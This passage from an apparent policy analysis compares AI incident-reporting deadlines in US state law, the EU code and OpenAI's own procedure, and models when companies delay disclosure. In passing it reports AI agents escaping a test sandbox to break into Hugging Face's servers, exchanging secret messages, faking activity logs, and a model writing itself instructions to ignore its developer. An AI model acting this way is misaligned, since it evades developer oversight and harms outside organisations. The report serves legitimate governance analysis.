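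Suppose a weakness common to several developers' test environments leads to one intrusion every ten days on average. Shortening the reporting window from 15 days to three could bring the warning forward by 12 days, which might prevent about one intrusion. But faster reporting helps other developers only if the authority also passes the warning on quickly, and the current rules do not ensure this. GovAI's *Improving Frontier AI Incident Reporting Regimes* (2026), a policy brief from an AI governance think tank, points out that the EU does not require developers to share lessons routinely across the industry. The American states set no deadline for passing a warning on.

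The other main argument for a fixed deadline is that a company free to choose when to report is likely to delay the worst news longest, because it loses little by disclosing a trivial incident at once and most by disclosing a serious one. Outsiders can't easily object, because the company can truthfully say for months that it is still investigating. Under a 72-hour rule, an authority can show that a report was late without judging whether the investigation was reasonable, as long as it knows when the 72 hours began and when the report arrived.

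New York has started to set up the administration that a short deadline needs. On 10 November its new Office of Digital Innovation, Governance, Integrity, and Trust opened a portal where large developers must register by 1 January 2027, according to Bot Mutiny's *New York's AI Safety Law Makes the Biggest AI Companies Report Disasters* (2026). They must also name points of contact in a separate disclosure statement, as Future of Privacy Forum's *The RAISE Act vs. SB 53* explains. In the Medicare case, Australian officials could have used such a list to find whom to call at OpenAI, but it would not have stopped OpenAI from using the wrong inbox in Canberra, which caused another day and a half of delay.

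### The White House demand and what the task force has built

Anthropic's disclosure that one of its models had submitted real visa applications during a test prompted the Super Intelligence Force's first action, a demand that developers report such incidents. It is usually quoted as a demand for immediate disclosure, but accounts differ. Hoefer writes that developers must immediately disclose incidents and move quickly to remedy any harm. In Gold (2026), *Trump AI directive sparks questions*, the task force tells companies to report rogue behaviour and to remediate it immediately. Gold's wording requires only the remediation to be immediate.

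The task force's four leaders warned AI companies against "delayed notification, inadequate corrective action, and a failure to take responsibility", as Stan (2026) reported in *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*. They did not specify a number of hours or define a trigger, so a company that reports on day 10 can't know whether it has complied.

The task force has since done more to encourage reporting than to compel it. It adopted its charter at its first formal meeting on 15 October (Gold, 2026, *White House's AI task force gets to work*), which started a 120-day period, ending on 12 February 2027, for settling how the government should handle AI. Emil Michael, the defence official in charge of the reporting system, is to design a way for developers to warn the government early of breaches, hacks and jailbreaks (prompts that get a model to ignore its safeguards).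 The meeting did not discuss new laws or rules, according to a White House account that Stan cites through Bloomberg. The task force also relies on a September accord in which OpenAI, Anthropic, Meta, Google, xAI and Nvidia committed to four layers of controls and audits. President Trump has called the accord "morally binding".

The day after that meeting, three federal agencies (the National Institute of Standards and Technology, the Cybersecurity and Infrastructure Security Agency and the National Security Agency) issued the most detailed product so far, a set of voluntary guidelines on incidents during the training and testing of advanced agents. According to Hoefer, their central term, "super intelligence control incident", covers significant actions that nobody instructed the agent to take and that compromise its operator's controls, whether or not anyone outside the company is affected.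 The agencies also defined near misses and opened channels for sharing information about both.

This is much broader than the state laws' definition, and the visa applications would probably qualify. But under the same practices, developers should reconstruct what the agents did, find the root cause, write an after-action report and strengthen their controls before restarting the system. A company can't do all of that in a few hours. The federal government wants both an early warning and a careful investigation, but has not yet set a deadline for either.

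In November the task force moved further towards incentives by urging federal agencies to limit the regulatory liability of companies that report critical incidents, according to Emergent's *White House Eases AI Liability to Boost Incident Reporting*, a short news item on a software company's website. If that account is right, officials had concluded within about a month that warnings alone would not get companies to report.

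### The case for investigating first

Early accounts of an incident are often wrong, and with AI agents a developer can easily be wrong about the cause. An agent that breaks into a server may have acted on its own, or it may have followed instructions that an attacker hid in a web page, a technique called prompt injection. The two can look the same on the first day, but they call for different warnings, because other developers need to know about the attacker in one case and about the model's own behaviour in the other. The federal agencies exclude attacker-directed incidents from their definition of a control incident, so a developer has to do some investigating before it can choose the right category.

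It can also take time to find out whose agent was responsible. GovAI recommends more reliable ways of attributing agents to their developers, which suggests that victims can't reliably identify the developer from their own logs. Five days passed between Hugging Face's announcement of its break-in and OpenAI's statement that its models were responsible. A report in the first hours could have named the wrong company or no company at all.

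A developer's lawyers may also worry that a hasty report, if mistaken, would break the state laws' ban on materially false or misleading statements about catastrophic risk. California's SB 53 exempts statements that were made in good faith and were reasonable in the circumstances. That exemption should cover an honest first report marked as provisional, but it would not cover a guess presented as a finding.

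The argument for investigating first assumes that the extra time produces a better account, and in the Medicare case it didn't reliably do so. OpenAI's email to Services Australia and its public post later that month gave conflicting accounts of credentials. This is only one case, and OpenAI was searching an enormous number of runs at the time, but it is the case in which the company most fully followed the policy of investigating first.

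Disclosure can also expose a weakness before anyone has repaired it. Security researchers usually deal with this through coordinated disclosure, in which whoever finds a flaw tells the software's maker privately and publishes only after a repair or an agreed period, often 90 days. If an agent has found a new way into widely used software, criminals can learn where to look from an early public announcement. OpenAI reserves the right to delay publishing details for this reason, among others.

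This is a good argument against early publication, but a much weaker one against an early report to an authority that keeps it confidential. Some risk remains, because somebody could leak or steal any extra copy of the report. The same argument favours telling the victim quickly, because the victim usually has to fix the vulnerability in its own system and can't start until it knows about it.

Developers also need time to sort out other people's rights. Gemini's intrusions involved Google, three other companies and an outside laboratory, so at least five organisations had an interest in what anyone said about the intrusions. A developer may need to work out who owns a server, read its contract with the laboratory and ask whether the police want it to keep quiet. OpenAI has had to notify more than 100 organisations. The developer can take some of these steps after sending the authority a short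 notice, but naming a victim in that notice before the victim has heard is not clearly better than waiting.

The legal work also protects the developer. Hoefer notes that a candid report shows what failed, when the company discovered it and what its engineers knew, which could help a plaintiff or a prosecutor as much as someone trying to prevent the next incident. The risk of criminal prosecution in the United States seems limited for now. Fischer and Presta explain that the federal computer crime statute requires proof of intentional unauthorised access, which is hard to establish against anyone when an agent acts by itself. The company could still face civil claims and regulators' penalties. Its lawyers therefore have good reason to review a report slowly, and an outsider cannot tell how much of that review is meant to protect the company.

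GovAI proposes piloting safe harbours, which promise lighter treatment to companies that report early and candidly. The task force's November proposal is similar. Both would give companies less reason to investigate before reporting, rather than more time to do so. Companies might still face private lawsuits under either proposal.

Finally, short deadlines may lead developers to send authorities many trivial reports. If the law requires a report within 72 hours of a reasonable belief, and the fine for not reporting is $1 million, a cautious lawyer will advise filing whenever there is doubt. OpenAI's six September incidents suggest how many events a large developer could report. In one, an unreleased model had inserted instructions into summaries of its own earlier work, including some that told it to ignore its developer's messages, and OpenAI found 27 affected summaries. An official who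 received a separate notice for each summary would learn little more than from a single notice.

This danger is remote under the present state laws because they make so few incidents reportable. According to GovAI, California officials said that even the Hugging Face break-in did not meet their threshold. The danger would grow if legislators followed GovAI's advice to include near misses and incidents during training, evaluation and internal use. A legislature that both widens the definition of a reportable incident and shortens the deadline would need to pay for more people to read the reports.

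### California's move from 72 hours to 15 days

California's SB 1047, which Governor Gavin Newsom vetoed in September 2024, would have given developers 72 hours to report a safety incident. SB 53, which he signed a year later, gives them 15 days. *California's SB 53*, from the Future of Privacy Forum, lists the 72-hour window among the vetoed bill's most controversial provisions, along with the power to shut a model down completely, safety duties before training begins, annual independent audits, and fines of up to 10% of the cost of the computing used for training, rising to 30% for later violations.

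The Forum does not name anyone who argued specifically for 15 days. In his veto message, Newsom called for regulation based on an "empirical trajectory analysis" of AI systems and their capabilities, which concerns the evidence for regulating at all. He then set up a working group, whose report emphasised whistleblower protections and alignment with leading safety practices. The law firm Fisher Phillips called the 72 hours aggressive, but it was commenting on the change rather than campaigning for it.

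The longer window therefore looks like part of a compromise. The legislature dropped or softened nearly every demanding provision of SB 1047, which satisfied some but not all of the bill's critics. Nothing in this history suggests that anyone chose 15 days by measuring how long an investigation takes. New York's return to 72 hours also looks like a bargain, since its legislature accepted much lower fines in the same negotiations.

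In urgent cases, SB 53 sets a 24-hour limit, which is stricter than the bill Newsom vetoed, but it gives developers more time in other cases. The legislature in effect accepted the argument for speed where a delay could kill someone and the argument for investigation everywhere else. This works only if the company recognises the danger quickly, which is one of the things an investigation is supposed to establish.

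### OpenAI's disclosure procedure

On 16 September 2026, OpenAI published a timetable for disclosing misalignment, which no law required. Kai Chen, a research lead on the company's alignment team, told Fried and Sabin that the industry had no framework with explicit disclosure standards and that OpenAI hoped its own would inform shared standards and regulations.

Any OpenAI employee may flag a suspected case. Safety and alignment teams then review it and place it on one of three tracks. The company aims to publish cases that are "ready for disclosure" within six business days, and those that need a "minor investigation" within 12. A "larger investigation", generally for complex cases involving third parties, takes longer and has no fixed limit. OpenAI may issue an initial notice before an investigation is complete, but it doesn't promise to. If colleagues overrule an employee's proposed disclosure,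 the employee may take the matter to senior leadership.

Six business days amount to eight to ten calendar days, and 12 amount to 16 to 18, or slightly more if there is a public holiday. The middle track is therefore a little slower than California's 15 days, although California requires only a confidential report by then, not publication. Few companies in any industry promise to publish their own failures within three weeks. The targets appear to run from when a case is assigned to a track, so time spent waiting for review may not count.

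The track with no limit covers the cases that have caused the most trouble. The Medicare breach was complex and involved a third party, so the new procedure would have let OpenAI take as long as it did without one. OpenAI published the procedure a week after emailing Services Australia and a week before Albanese told the public. The six incidents it disclosed that day all involved unreleased research models or training runs, according to Constantin (2026) in *“Not solved”: OpenAI discloses six new model incidents*, and did not include the Medicare breach. OpenAI may have had a good reason for leaving it out, since Services Australia had confirmed the vulnerability only the day before. But the omission shows how the procedure would work in the cases that matter most to outsiders.

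OpenAI also decides which track a case belongs on, and whether it is misalignment at all. The appeal to senior leadership protects an employee who wants to publish, but senior leaders have the most to lose from an embarrassing disclosure. OpenAI said it would favour transparency when an incident's significance is uncertain, and that it wanted to develop more objective criteria with other developers, researchers, standards bodies and regulators. Until it does, two careful reviewers could put the same case on different tracks, and the public would hear about it weeks or months later on one track than on the other.

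The first six reports also show how little the targets affect detection. Fried and Sabin date the earliest incident to October 2025. OpenAI's *Our framework for reporting model misalignment* describes the reports as covering behaviour the company had observed in the previous six months, or since about mid-March. If both statements are accurate, OpenAI took at least four and a half months to notice the October incident. It published all six reports on one day, so most were probably also published later than the new targets would allow.

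OpenAI's reason for publishing fits both views. Constantin reported that the company wrote that outsiders should be able to check the evidence behind decisions about how AI development proceeds. Faster reporting lets them start checking sooner, but they can't do much with a two-line notice, and the fuller account they need takes time to prepare.

OpenAI's *Frontier Governance Framework* sets out a different procedure for reports that the law requires. OpenAI uses this document to meet SB 53's requirement for a published safety framework, so the company could face a penalty for breaking it. Staff first assess whether an event counts as an AI safety incident and how severe it is. Response teams then investigate its root cause, scope and impact. The company also analyses whether it has a duty to report, and if it does, it files a report by the required deadline, using the relevant information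 from the investigation. The framework sets no time limit for the earlier steps.

OpenAI may well do several of these steps at once, since it describes the legal analysis as part of its response to an incident. But if it follows the order listed, the legal analysis comes last. That might be safe under California's "discovering" trigger, but it would be dangerous under Illinois's reasonable-belief trigger, which can be met before the legal analysis is finished.

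After the Medicare breach became public, OpenAI moved a good way towards early reporting. It admitted that it should have shared preliminary findings sooner, as Fischer and Presta note, and promised to tell affected parties immediately in future. In Dynamic Business' *What the OpenAI apology to parliament means for your business*, Des Viranna of Altis Consulting welcomed the commitments but added that "they came after the event and only when a parliament asked for them". That is fair about the promise to affected parties but slightly unfair about the September timetable, which OpenAI published before the inquiry.

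OpenAI has also asked for some stricter laws. According to Fortune (2026), in August it urged California to require monitoring of new models for serious incidents, such as break-ins, during training and evaluation, and to mandate stronger cybersecurity. A monitoring duty would reduce the detection lag, which no reporting deadline can do. It would also uncover more incidents to report, which would make the argument over deadlines more important.

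### Where the two views part

Both sides accept that victims should hear quickly and that the full facts take longer to establish. They disagree over deadlines largely because they disagree on four questions of fact. The AI reporting laws are too new to have produced enough evidence to settle these questions, so most of the evidence has to come from older industries.

The two views differ partly on whether companies will use the whole reporting window. Suppose a developer has ten incidents and understands eight of them after two days and the other two after 12. If it files each report as soon as it understands the incident, the average reporting lag is four days under a 15-day window. A 72-hour window would lower the average to 2.2 days, but two reports would be incomplete. If the developer always files on the last permitted day, the averages are 15 days and three days. Shortening the window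 therefore saves either about two days or 12, depending on when developers choose to file, which nobody has yet measured. Someone who expects companies to report when ready can reasonably regard the 15-day limit as harmless, while someone who expects them to wait will expect to hear nothing for 15 days.

The case for a short deadline also assumes that companies will obey it. An authority can punish a late report only if it learns of the incident and can establish when the reporting period began, and the company holds most of the evidence for that date. In New York, the state may charge up to $1,000 a day for breaking the rules on disclosure statements, according to Future of Privacy Forum, but the fine for a late incident report has a maximum and no daily rate. Courts are to scale that fine to the severity of the violation, which may not include the length of the delay. If it doesn't, a company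 that has already missed the deadline has little financial reason to hurry. If only conscientious companies meet the deadline, they could look worse than their rivals, because the public would hear mainly about their incidents.

Control over the start of the clock could matter more than the length of the window. Suppose a company takes 12 days to decide that an event is reportable. If a 72-hour window starts with that decision, the report is due on day 15, the same day as under a 15-day window that started when an engineer first noticed the problem. New York and Illinois have therefore gained very little by choosing 72 hours if companies can postpone the start at will. But if an objective trigger such as reasonable belief binds companies, they do have to report sooner, and the objection that they need more time becomes serious.

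The harm from errors in early reports is the hardest of the four to estimate, because it depends on what the recipient does with a mistaken report. If a developer wrongly tells an agency that a model may have entered its server, somebody spends a day checking logs. But if it wrongly tells a government that a model has copied itself onto outside computers, officials might alert other countries or order the company to shut systems down, and a correction two days later would not undo that. The harm also depends on how quickly the company can find the cause. A company that would know the cause by day 10 has a good argument against a three-day limit, but one that still doesn't fully know it after a month, as happened to OpenAI in the Medicare case, gains little accuracy from having 15 days.

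## Report in stages, or first fix what must be reported: two further views

A rule can get both early and accurate reports by requiring a short notice first and fuller reports at later deadlines. The European Union uses this approach, called staged reporting, in its AI code of practice and in two cybersecurity laws. Other critics of the current rules, including the think tank GovAI, are less concerned with the length of the deadline. They say companies had no clear duty to report most of the 2026 incidents, so a shorter deadline would have changed nothing. They want to widen the definitions of what must be reported and reward companies that come forward.

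### How staged reporting works

In the EU code, Samwald and colleagues spread nine items of information over three kinds of report. The initial report is due 2 to 15 days after the developer becomes aware of its model's involvement in an incident. It covers the first seven items, from the dates of the incident to the company's response and recommendations.

Until the developer resolves the incident, it must send an intermediate report at least every four weeks. Each intermediate report updates the first one and adds the other two items as they become available. One is a root-cause analysis, which describes the model's outputs, the inputs that produced them and any safeguards that failed. The other is any related pattern from the developer's monitoring, such as data on near misses. The final report must contain all nine items and is due within 60 days of resolution.

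Suppose a developer learns on 1 March that its model has carried out a serious cyberattack. The initial report is due on 6 March, and updates are due by 3 April and 1 May. If the developer resolves the incident on 10 May, it must file the final report by 9 July, 130 days after it learned of the attack.

An incident counts as resolved once the developer has adopted measures to repair the harm, where possible, and to deal with the related risks. The developer decides when this has happened, which has some odd results. A company that resolves an incident in three days owes no updates and need not explain the cause until day 63, while one that never resolves it must keep sending updates but never owes a final report.

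The code's first report is also fairly demanding for an early notice. The EU's NIS2 directive requires organisations in sectors such as energy, transport, health and cloud computing to give an early warning within 24 hours of becoming aware of a significant incident. That warning need only indicate, where applicable, whether the organisation suspects a malicious act and whether the incident could affect other countries. The Digital Operational Resilience Act (DORA) sets a similar sequence of reports for banks, insurers and other financial firms.

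| Rule | First notice | Second report | Final report |
|---|---|---|---|
| EU code for AI models | 2 to 15 days after awareness of the model's involvement | Within four weeks of the first, then at least every four weeks until resolution | Within 60 days of resolution |
| NIS2 | 24 hours after awareness | 72 hours after awareness, with a first assessment of severity and impact | One month after the second report, or a progress report if the incident is still going on |
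| DORA | 4 hours after the firm classifies the incident as major, and within 24 hours of awareness | 72 hours after the first notice | One month after the latest intermediate report |

DORA's two limits on the first notice are meant to stop firms from postponing the classification. They don't entirely succeed, because a firm that classifies an incident as major only after the first day still has four hours from that decision to send the notice. NIS2 also sets a deadline for the authority, which should send the organisation initial feedback within 24 hours of the early warning where possible. The American AI laws set no deadline for the authority.

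If NIS2's timetable had applied to OpenAI in the Medicare case from 12 August, the company would have had to submit a warning by 13 August, a first assessment by 15 August and a final report by 15 September. Under the code's five-day limit for cybersecurity breaches, a first report would have been due by 17 August and an update by 14 September. OpenAI's changes to its account of the credentials would then have been ordinary corrections between stages.

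California's SB 53 is nearly the reverse of this design. Its reporting form requires only four things: the date, the reasons the incident qualifies, a short plain description, and whether the incident involved internal use of a model. A company could complete the form in an hour or two but has 15 days to submit it, and later amendments are optional.

### Objections to staged reporting

Staging multiplies paperwork. The cyberattack in the example produces four European reports, and if it also met the American definition, California, New York and Illinois would each require one more. A bank that builds its own credit-scoring system could owe reports under both DORA and Article 73 of the AI Act. The law firm A&O Shearman's note *The European Commission publishes draft guidance for serious AI incidents* describes how the Commission acknowledged that one event may trigger several duties and explained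 how the Act limits the overlap. A company with $500 million in revenue can afford seven reports. The greater burden is probably on the few engineers who understand the incident, since they are also trying to contain it.

An early notice may also contain too little to use. NIST's *Information Sharing, Incident Reporting, and Incident Response*, a set of slides on frontier AI risks from the US standards agency, advises against timelines that leave no room for thorough analysis. Staged reporting meets this objection only if the authority accepts that the first notice will be incomplete, and the EU's AI Office may not. *OpenAI Filed A Serious Incident Report It May Not Have Owed* (Hennis, 2026) reports that a Commission spokesperson said in September that incident reports are "not just a tick-box" and that companies must be precise about the measures they intend to take. The office also judged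 OpenAI's report on the Hugging Face break-in insufficient. If an authority faults provisional reports for being incomplete, developers will hold them back until they have the full account.

Companies may also delay disclosing information in the later reports. The code requires an intermediate report to add new information only "as available", so a company could meet every four-week deadline for a year while adding almost nothing. An official can easily see that an update has arrived, but needs technical staff to judge whether the investigation behind it has stalled. Outsiders can't check either, because the reports are confidential.

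These are reasons to design the stages carefully, and I would not call any of them a reason to prefer a single report.

 A single report can be just as thin, and nobody then has to complete it.

### Whether California's law covered the Hugging Face break-in

Staged deadlines don't matter if the event isn't reportable. At a legislative hearing on 10 August, Jonathan Snow of California's Office of Emergency Services said that the break-in "did not meet the threshold" for a report under SB 53, according to Mission Local, a San Francisco news site. A spokesperson for the office later said that the law "is not intended to make every cybersecurity incident involving an AI company reportable".

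LawAI, a legal research group, considers the answer "far from clear". The break-in injured nobody, so it could probably qualify only as deception of the developer, the one category that requires no actual harm. OpenAI's agents left one another secret messages and faked parts of their own activity logs, which sounds much like such deception.

KQED's *How OpenAI’s Models Escaped Their Sandbox and Slipped Past California's AI Law* gives another reason to think the law didn't apply: the law expressly excludes the kind of evaluation OpenAI was running. But the exclusion covers only an evaluation "designed to elicit this behavior". OpenAI designed its test to elicit hacking, and the exclusion arguably doesn't cover the forged logs unless OpenAI designed the test to elicit those too.

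The harder condition to meet is that the deception must demonstrate "materially increased catastrophic risk". One official could reasonably decide that it doesn't, because the agents were trying to cheat on a test, while another could decide that agents able to hide an attack on an outside company from their own developer have shown exactly the risk the legislature had in mind. Snow spoke 16 days before METR published its investigation, so his office may not have known about the faked logs.

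New York and Illinois will use the same definition from January. If California's officials are right, the 72-hour deadlines in those states would not have produced a report on the break-in either. State Senator Scott Wiener, who wrote SB 53 and the vetoed SB 1047, told Mission Local he believed SB 1047 would have covered the break-in. Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan, who chairs the committee that held the hearing, said it was unclear whether anyone was complying with SB 53.

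### The same dispute in Europe

OpenAI reported the break-in to the EU's AI Office, but lawyers disagree about whether it had to. Fischer and Presta write that the Act's definition of a serious incident arguably doesn't cover the break-in, since it caused none of the harms the Act lists. The Commission's guidelines count cybersecurity breaches as serious incidents, but they aren't binding.

The code of practice, which OpenAI has signed, sets a five-day limit for reporting such breaches. But the code's glossary gives the Act's own definitions priority wherever the two conflict, so a developer's lawyer could argue that a breach is reportable only if it also causes one of the harms listed in the Act. *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting—If We're Lucky* (Herbosch, 2026), however, concludes that the break-in was reportable but that future incidents may not be.

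A separate argument relies on Article 2(8) of the Act, which exempts research, testing and development before a model reaches the market. Küsters argues in *The OpenAI-Hugging Face Incident* that the break-in therefore probably falls outside the reporting rules. But the exemption doesn't cover testing in real-world conditions, and MLex (2026), a regulatory news service, reports that it is unclear whether the exemption applies when a model escapes a supposedly contained test and affects real systems. In this case, OpenAI intended the test to be contained, but it affected Hugging Face's servers.

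The reporting duty also applies only once a model is on the market, as TNW's *OpenAI has filed an EU incident report on the hijacked German wiki* points out, and OpenAI said that the model mainly responsible was an internal one it had never released. Andrš (2026), however, argues in *You Don't Have to Sell It to Be Bound by It* that the Act may still cover models a company keeps in-house. Even if it does not, GPT-5.6 Sol's part in the attack might be enough to trigger the duty. OpenAI's first statement, which KQED quotes, named Sol alongside "an even more capable pre-release model", wording that suggests Sol was already on the market.

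The German wiki is even harder to fit into the definition, and TNW concludes that unintended behaviour without a concrete consequence has no obvious reporting deadline. OpenAI reported it anyway. Hennis suggests that a narrow reading of the law would have looked bad just after the company had admitted that its disclosure practices needed to expand. That pressure arose because researchers had exposed the episode, so it won't exist for an incident that outsiders haven't found.

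### GovAI's proposals

GovAI argues that the public learned of the recent incidents from independent researchers, government evaluators, the hacked companies and developers' voluntary statements, even though several jurisdictions already required incident reports. Its September 2026 brief makes seven recommendations, none of them for a shorter reporting deadline.

Two of them would widen mandatory reporting to include near misses, as well as incidents that models cause during training, evaluation and internal use. The Hugging Face break-in would clearly qualify, whether or not OpenAI had released the model. OpenAI judged the failed attempts to get around access controls at the Australian Institute of Health and Welfare to be below its own threshold for disclosure, but they would probably qualify too.

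Hennis notes that, under the EU code, a near miss can already require a company to reassess its safety framework or update its report on a model. Companies must therefore keep track of near misses, but they do not have to file a separate report on any of them.

Deciding which events must be reported would be difficult. Wei and Heim (2025), in *Designing Incident Reporting Systems for Harms from General-Purpose AI*, separate a flaw in a system, such as a gap in a test environment's defences, from a near miss, an event that could have caused harm. An agent that tries to access something off limits, is blocked and gives up has arguably produced a near miss, and a large developer's agents may do that thousands of times a day. The Institute for Security and Technology (2026) describes a discouraging precedent in American cybersecurity law. Congress passed an incident-reporting act for critical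 infrastructure in 2022, with a 72-hour deadline, but four years later there was still no settled definition of a reportable incident. The definition clearly matters more than the deadline in that case, since the 72 hours can't start without it. But a government that insists on settling the definition first may also wait for years.

Most of GovAI's other recommendations concern what happens after a report, including independent investigations of sufficiently serious incidents and near misses. METR and Redwood Research investigated the Hugging Face break-in, but on OpenAI's terms. According to Mission Local, they could examine only the 18 days from 26 June to 13 July, although OpenAI had detected irregular activity in May. They also agreed not to examine how well the company had investigated and responded. These limits excluded much of what a regulator would need to judge a late report.

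Legislators may resist mandatory outside scrutiny. *Toward a Federal Framework*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, reports that California and New York removed mandatory third-party evaluation of models from their bills, while Illinois kept it. Investigating an incident differs from evaluating a model, but it would raise similar objections about cost and trade secrets.

GovAI also recommends that the rules specify what data developers must preserve. The EU code requires them to keep relevant records for at least five years. Such records matter for deadlines because logs and internal messages can show when a company learned of an incident. GovAI's remaining proposals are more reliable ways to trace agents to their developers, plans to fix failures, checks that companies carry out those plans, and safe harbours.

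### Safe harbours and the aviation scheme

*Responsible Reporting for Frontier AI Development*, from the AI policy think tank IAPS, proposed a safe harbour that would protect developers from legal liability arising from taking part in a reporting scheme. For a voluntary scheme, it suggested that developers pay a sum in advance and get it back in instalments as long as they take part in good faith. A company that hid incidents would risk losing money it had already paid.

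Existing rules offer much less protection. Signatories of the EU code recognise that reporting is "not an admission of wrongdoing", and the Commission repeated the point when it published its reporting template, according to act legal's *Serious incident reporting under the EU AI Act*. That statement doesn't stop a regulator or plaintiff from using the facts in the report.

American aviation has a more generous arrangement. Since 1976 NASA has collected confidential safety reports from pilots, air traffic controllers and others on behalf of the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA), which regulates them. A pilot who enters restricted airspace by mistake can report it to NASA, which removes the identifying details and returns a dated slip as proof of filing. If the FAA later discovers the violation by other means, it may still record the violation, but it won't fine the pilot or suspend their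 licence.

An FAA advisory circular sets the conditions for this protection. The pilot must have filed within ten days of the violation, or of the date when the pilot knew or should have known of it. The violation must have been inadvertent, and must not have involved a crime, an accident or a lack of competence. The FAA must also not have found the pilot in violation during the previous five years. Filing is voluntary, so a pilot who misses the deadline breaks no rule but loses the protection. The deadline works because filing promptly takes little effort and may spare the pilot a penalty.

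Several features of the scheme would be hard to copy for AI. NASA has no power to punish pilots, whereas Illinois will require developers to send incident reports to its Attorney General, the state's chief lawyer. Removing names protects one pilot among hundreds of thousands, but only a handful of companies train the largest models, so a technical description could easily identify the developer. The protection also matters less to a company, because a pilot might lose a livelihood, while a developer faces a state fine of at most $1 million for a first violation. The developer may worry far more about private lawsuits, which a state regulator can't waive by itself.

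The aviation scheme also excludes accidents, which aircraft operators must report immediately to the National Transportation Safety Board through a separate mandatory system. A faithful copy would therefore offer leniency for near misses but probably not for a break-in at another company. Wei and Heim found that this separation is normal in the industries they reviewed. Few systems try both to learn from incidents and to punish those responsible, because the threat of a fine discourages voluntary reports. The FAA has at least eight voluntary programmes for different groups of aviation workers, which suggests that a single reporting office for AI may not be enough.

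Voluntary reporting can cover most incidents when reporters have little to fear. Wei and Heim cite an estimate that 91% of wildlife collisions with commercial aircraft reached the FAA's reporting systems. But these collisions are rarely anyone's fault, whereas a developer whose agent breaks into a government website can expect difficult questions about its safeguards. California's Attorney General opened an investigation after OpenAI disclosed the Hugging Face break-in.

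### Why a wider trigger still needs a deadline

Supporters of short deadlines can accept nearly all of GovAI's proposals and still object that a company required to report, but given no deadline, will choose its own. The EU AI Act requires reports of serious incidents only "without undue delay". OpenAI's report on the wiki shows how little an outsider can learn from that phrase. People using OpenAI's network were browsing the site on 21 June, and the Commission confirmed on 7 September that it had a report. Hennis notes that neither the Commission nor OpenAI said when the company had filed it or under which provision. The report might have arrived in July, which would be fairly prompt, or after the researchers published their findings on 4 September.

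A safe harbour needs a deadline for the same reason. If a company could claim leniency at any time, it would do best to stay silent until a journalist or regulator was about to find the incident, and then report it. The aviation scheme prevents this with a ten-day limit for reporting and a dated slip from NASA as proof of filing.

A longer list of reportable events could have different deadlines for different events. Learning of a failed intrusion a month late usually does an authority little harm, so developers could report near misses in a monthly batch, while a break-in at another company would require a notice within days. Batching would also spare officials thousands of separate notices. But developers would then have a reason to classify a doubtful event as a near miss, because they could wait several more weeks to report it.

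## Why a company might wait: a model of the decision to file

Loose categories and long deadlines matter only if a company wants the extra time. That depends on what it gains from each day of silence and what it risks if somebody else reveals the incident. A small model makes this trade-off explicit. Its dollar figures and probabilities are illustrative, since nobody has measured them for an AI developer.

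### Silence against exposure

Suppose a company has noticed an incident that it must report within 15 days. Each day of silence is worth *b* dollars to the company, perhaps because customers keep signing up or a funding round is still open. Each day, outsiders uncover the incident with probability *q*. If they do so before the company reports it, the company loses *L* dollars more than if it had reported first.

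A company that stays silent for one more day therefore gains *b* and loses *qL* on average. If *b* is larger than *qL*, it waits until the deadline. Otherwise it files at once. It never chooses a day in between unless *b*, *q* or *L* changes, because a company that gains by waiting on day 1 also gains by waiting on day 6.

Suppose *b* is $200,000, *L* is $10 million and *q* is 1%. A day of silence then brings in $200,000 and costs $100,000 on average, so the company waits. Over the full 15 days it can expect to gain about $1.4 million, slightly less than 15 times $100,000 because there is a 14% chance that outsiders end the silence early. If *q* is 3%, a day of silence costs $300,000 on average, so the company files immediately. The decision changes at 2%, so a small change in the chance of exposure can bring a report forward by two weeks.

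In practice, *q* changes over time. It jumps when a journalist calls, and the model then predicts immediate disclosure. Google did roughly this when *The Wall Street Journal* asked about Gemini's intrusions. *q* can also fall as victims delete old server logs, so a company that has stayed quiet for months may have less reason to report than it did at first.

Exposure also requires somebody to understand what they have found. Schaefer (2022) separates the likelihood of a leak from the chance that investors understand what the leaked information means. The moderator of the German wiki saw the agents' posts in June, but the public didn't learn whose agents they were until September. *q* was therefore still low for most of the summer, even though the leak had already happened.

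OpenAI's email to Services Australia fits the model badly. Without the email, the breach might never have come out, so *q* was probably very small. A company that weighed only *b* against *qL* would have said nothing. OpenAI may have wanted to warn the agency, or may have feared that an employee would talk. The model can include a wish to warn the victim by subtracting the value of the warning from *b*. With *q* at 1%, a company that valued the warning at more than $100,000 a day would file at once.

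### One-off fines and daily fines

In the model so far, the company obeys the deadline. Now suppose that a late report carries a one-off fine of $1 million, which the authority imposes half the time. The expected fine is $500,000, whether the report is one day late or 100 days late. A company that gains $100,000 a day from silence recovers that sum in roughly five days, so it would expect to lose money by filing two days late and make money by filing 20 days late.

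Suppose 100 such companies each benefit from staying silent until a particular date, for example the day a funding round closes. Two companies reach that date on each day from day 1 to day 50.

- On each of days 1 to 14, two companies file, because they no longer gain from silence.
- On day 15, 12 companies file: the two whose date has arrived and ten that would gain from another one to five days, but not enough to cover the expected fine.
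- From day 16 to day 20, nobody files.
- On each of days 21 to 50, two companies file late.

The result is a spike on the last permitted day, a gap just after it and a long tail of 60 late reports. If the one-off fine is replaced with one of $250,000 for each day of lateness, again imposed half the time, each late day costs $125,000 on average and brings in only $100,000, so nobody files late. All 72 companies that would have waited until day 15 or beyond now file on day 15, which removes the tail and makes the spike six times as large. A big spike can therefore be a sign that the deadline is working.

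A daily fine has this effect only if it exceeds the daily gain, *b*. At $1,000 a day, the rate New York may charge for breaking its rules on disclosure statements, all 60 late companies would still file late. If companies differ in what they gain from silence, a moderate daily fine reduces late filing but doesn't eliminate it. Company size also matters. Annual revenue of $500 million, the threshold for a large developer, is about $1.4 million a day, so a *b* of $200,000 is modest. If *b* were $2 million and nothing else changed, the company would recover the expected one-off fine in about six hours.

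Marinovic and Varas (2016), in *No news is good news*, study a more elaborate version of this decision, in which a manager hides bad news from investors and risks a lawsuit if it comes out. The expected cost of hiding per unit of time, which corresponds to *qL*, is the arrival rate of public news multiplied by the expected legal cost. When they let the costs grow with the length of the silence, firms delay less if disclosing late costs more than disclosing early. A daily fine has the same effect. They also model a firm whose patent expires on a known date, after which bad news about the product matters less. The firm holds back bad news until the date approaches, and reports cluster just before it. A longer patent makes the firm slower to reveal the news.

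### Why silence is worth anything

In principle, staying silent should not protect any manager. If investors know that a manager has information and can disclose it truthfully at no cost, they will assume the worst when the manager says nothing. The manager with the best news therefore discloses, followed by the one with the next best, until only those with the worst news are left. Economists call this unravelling.

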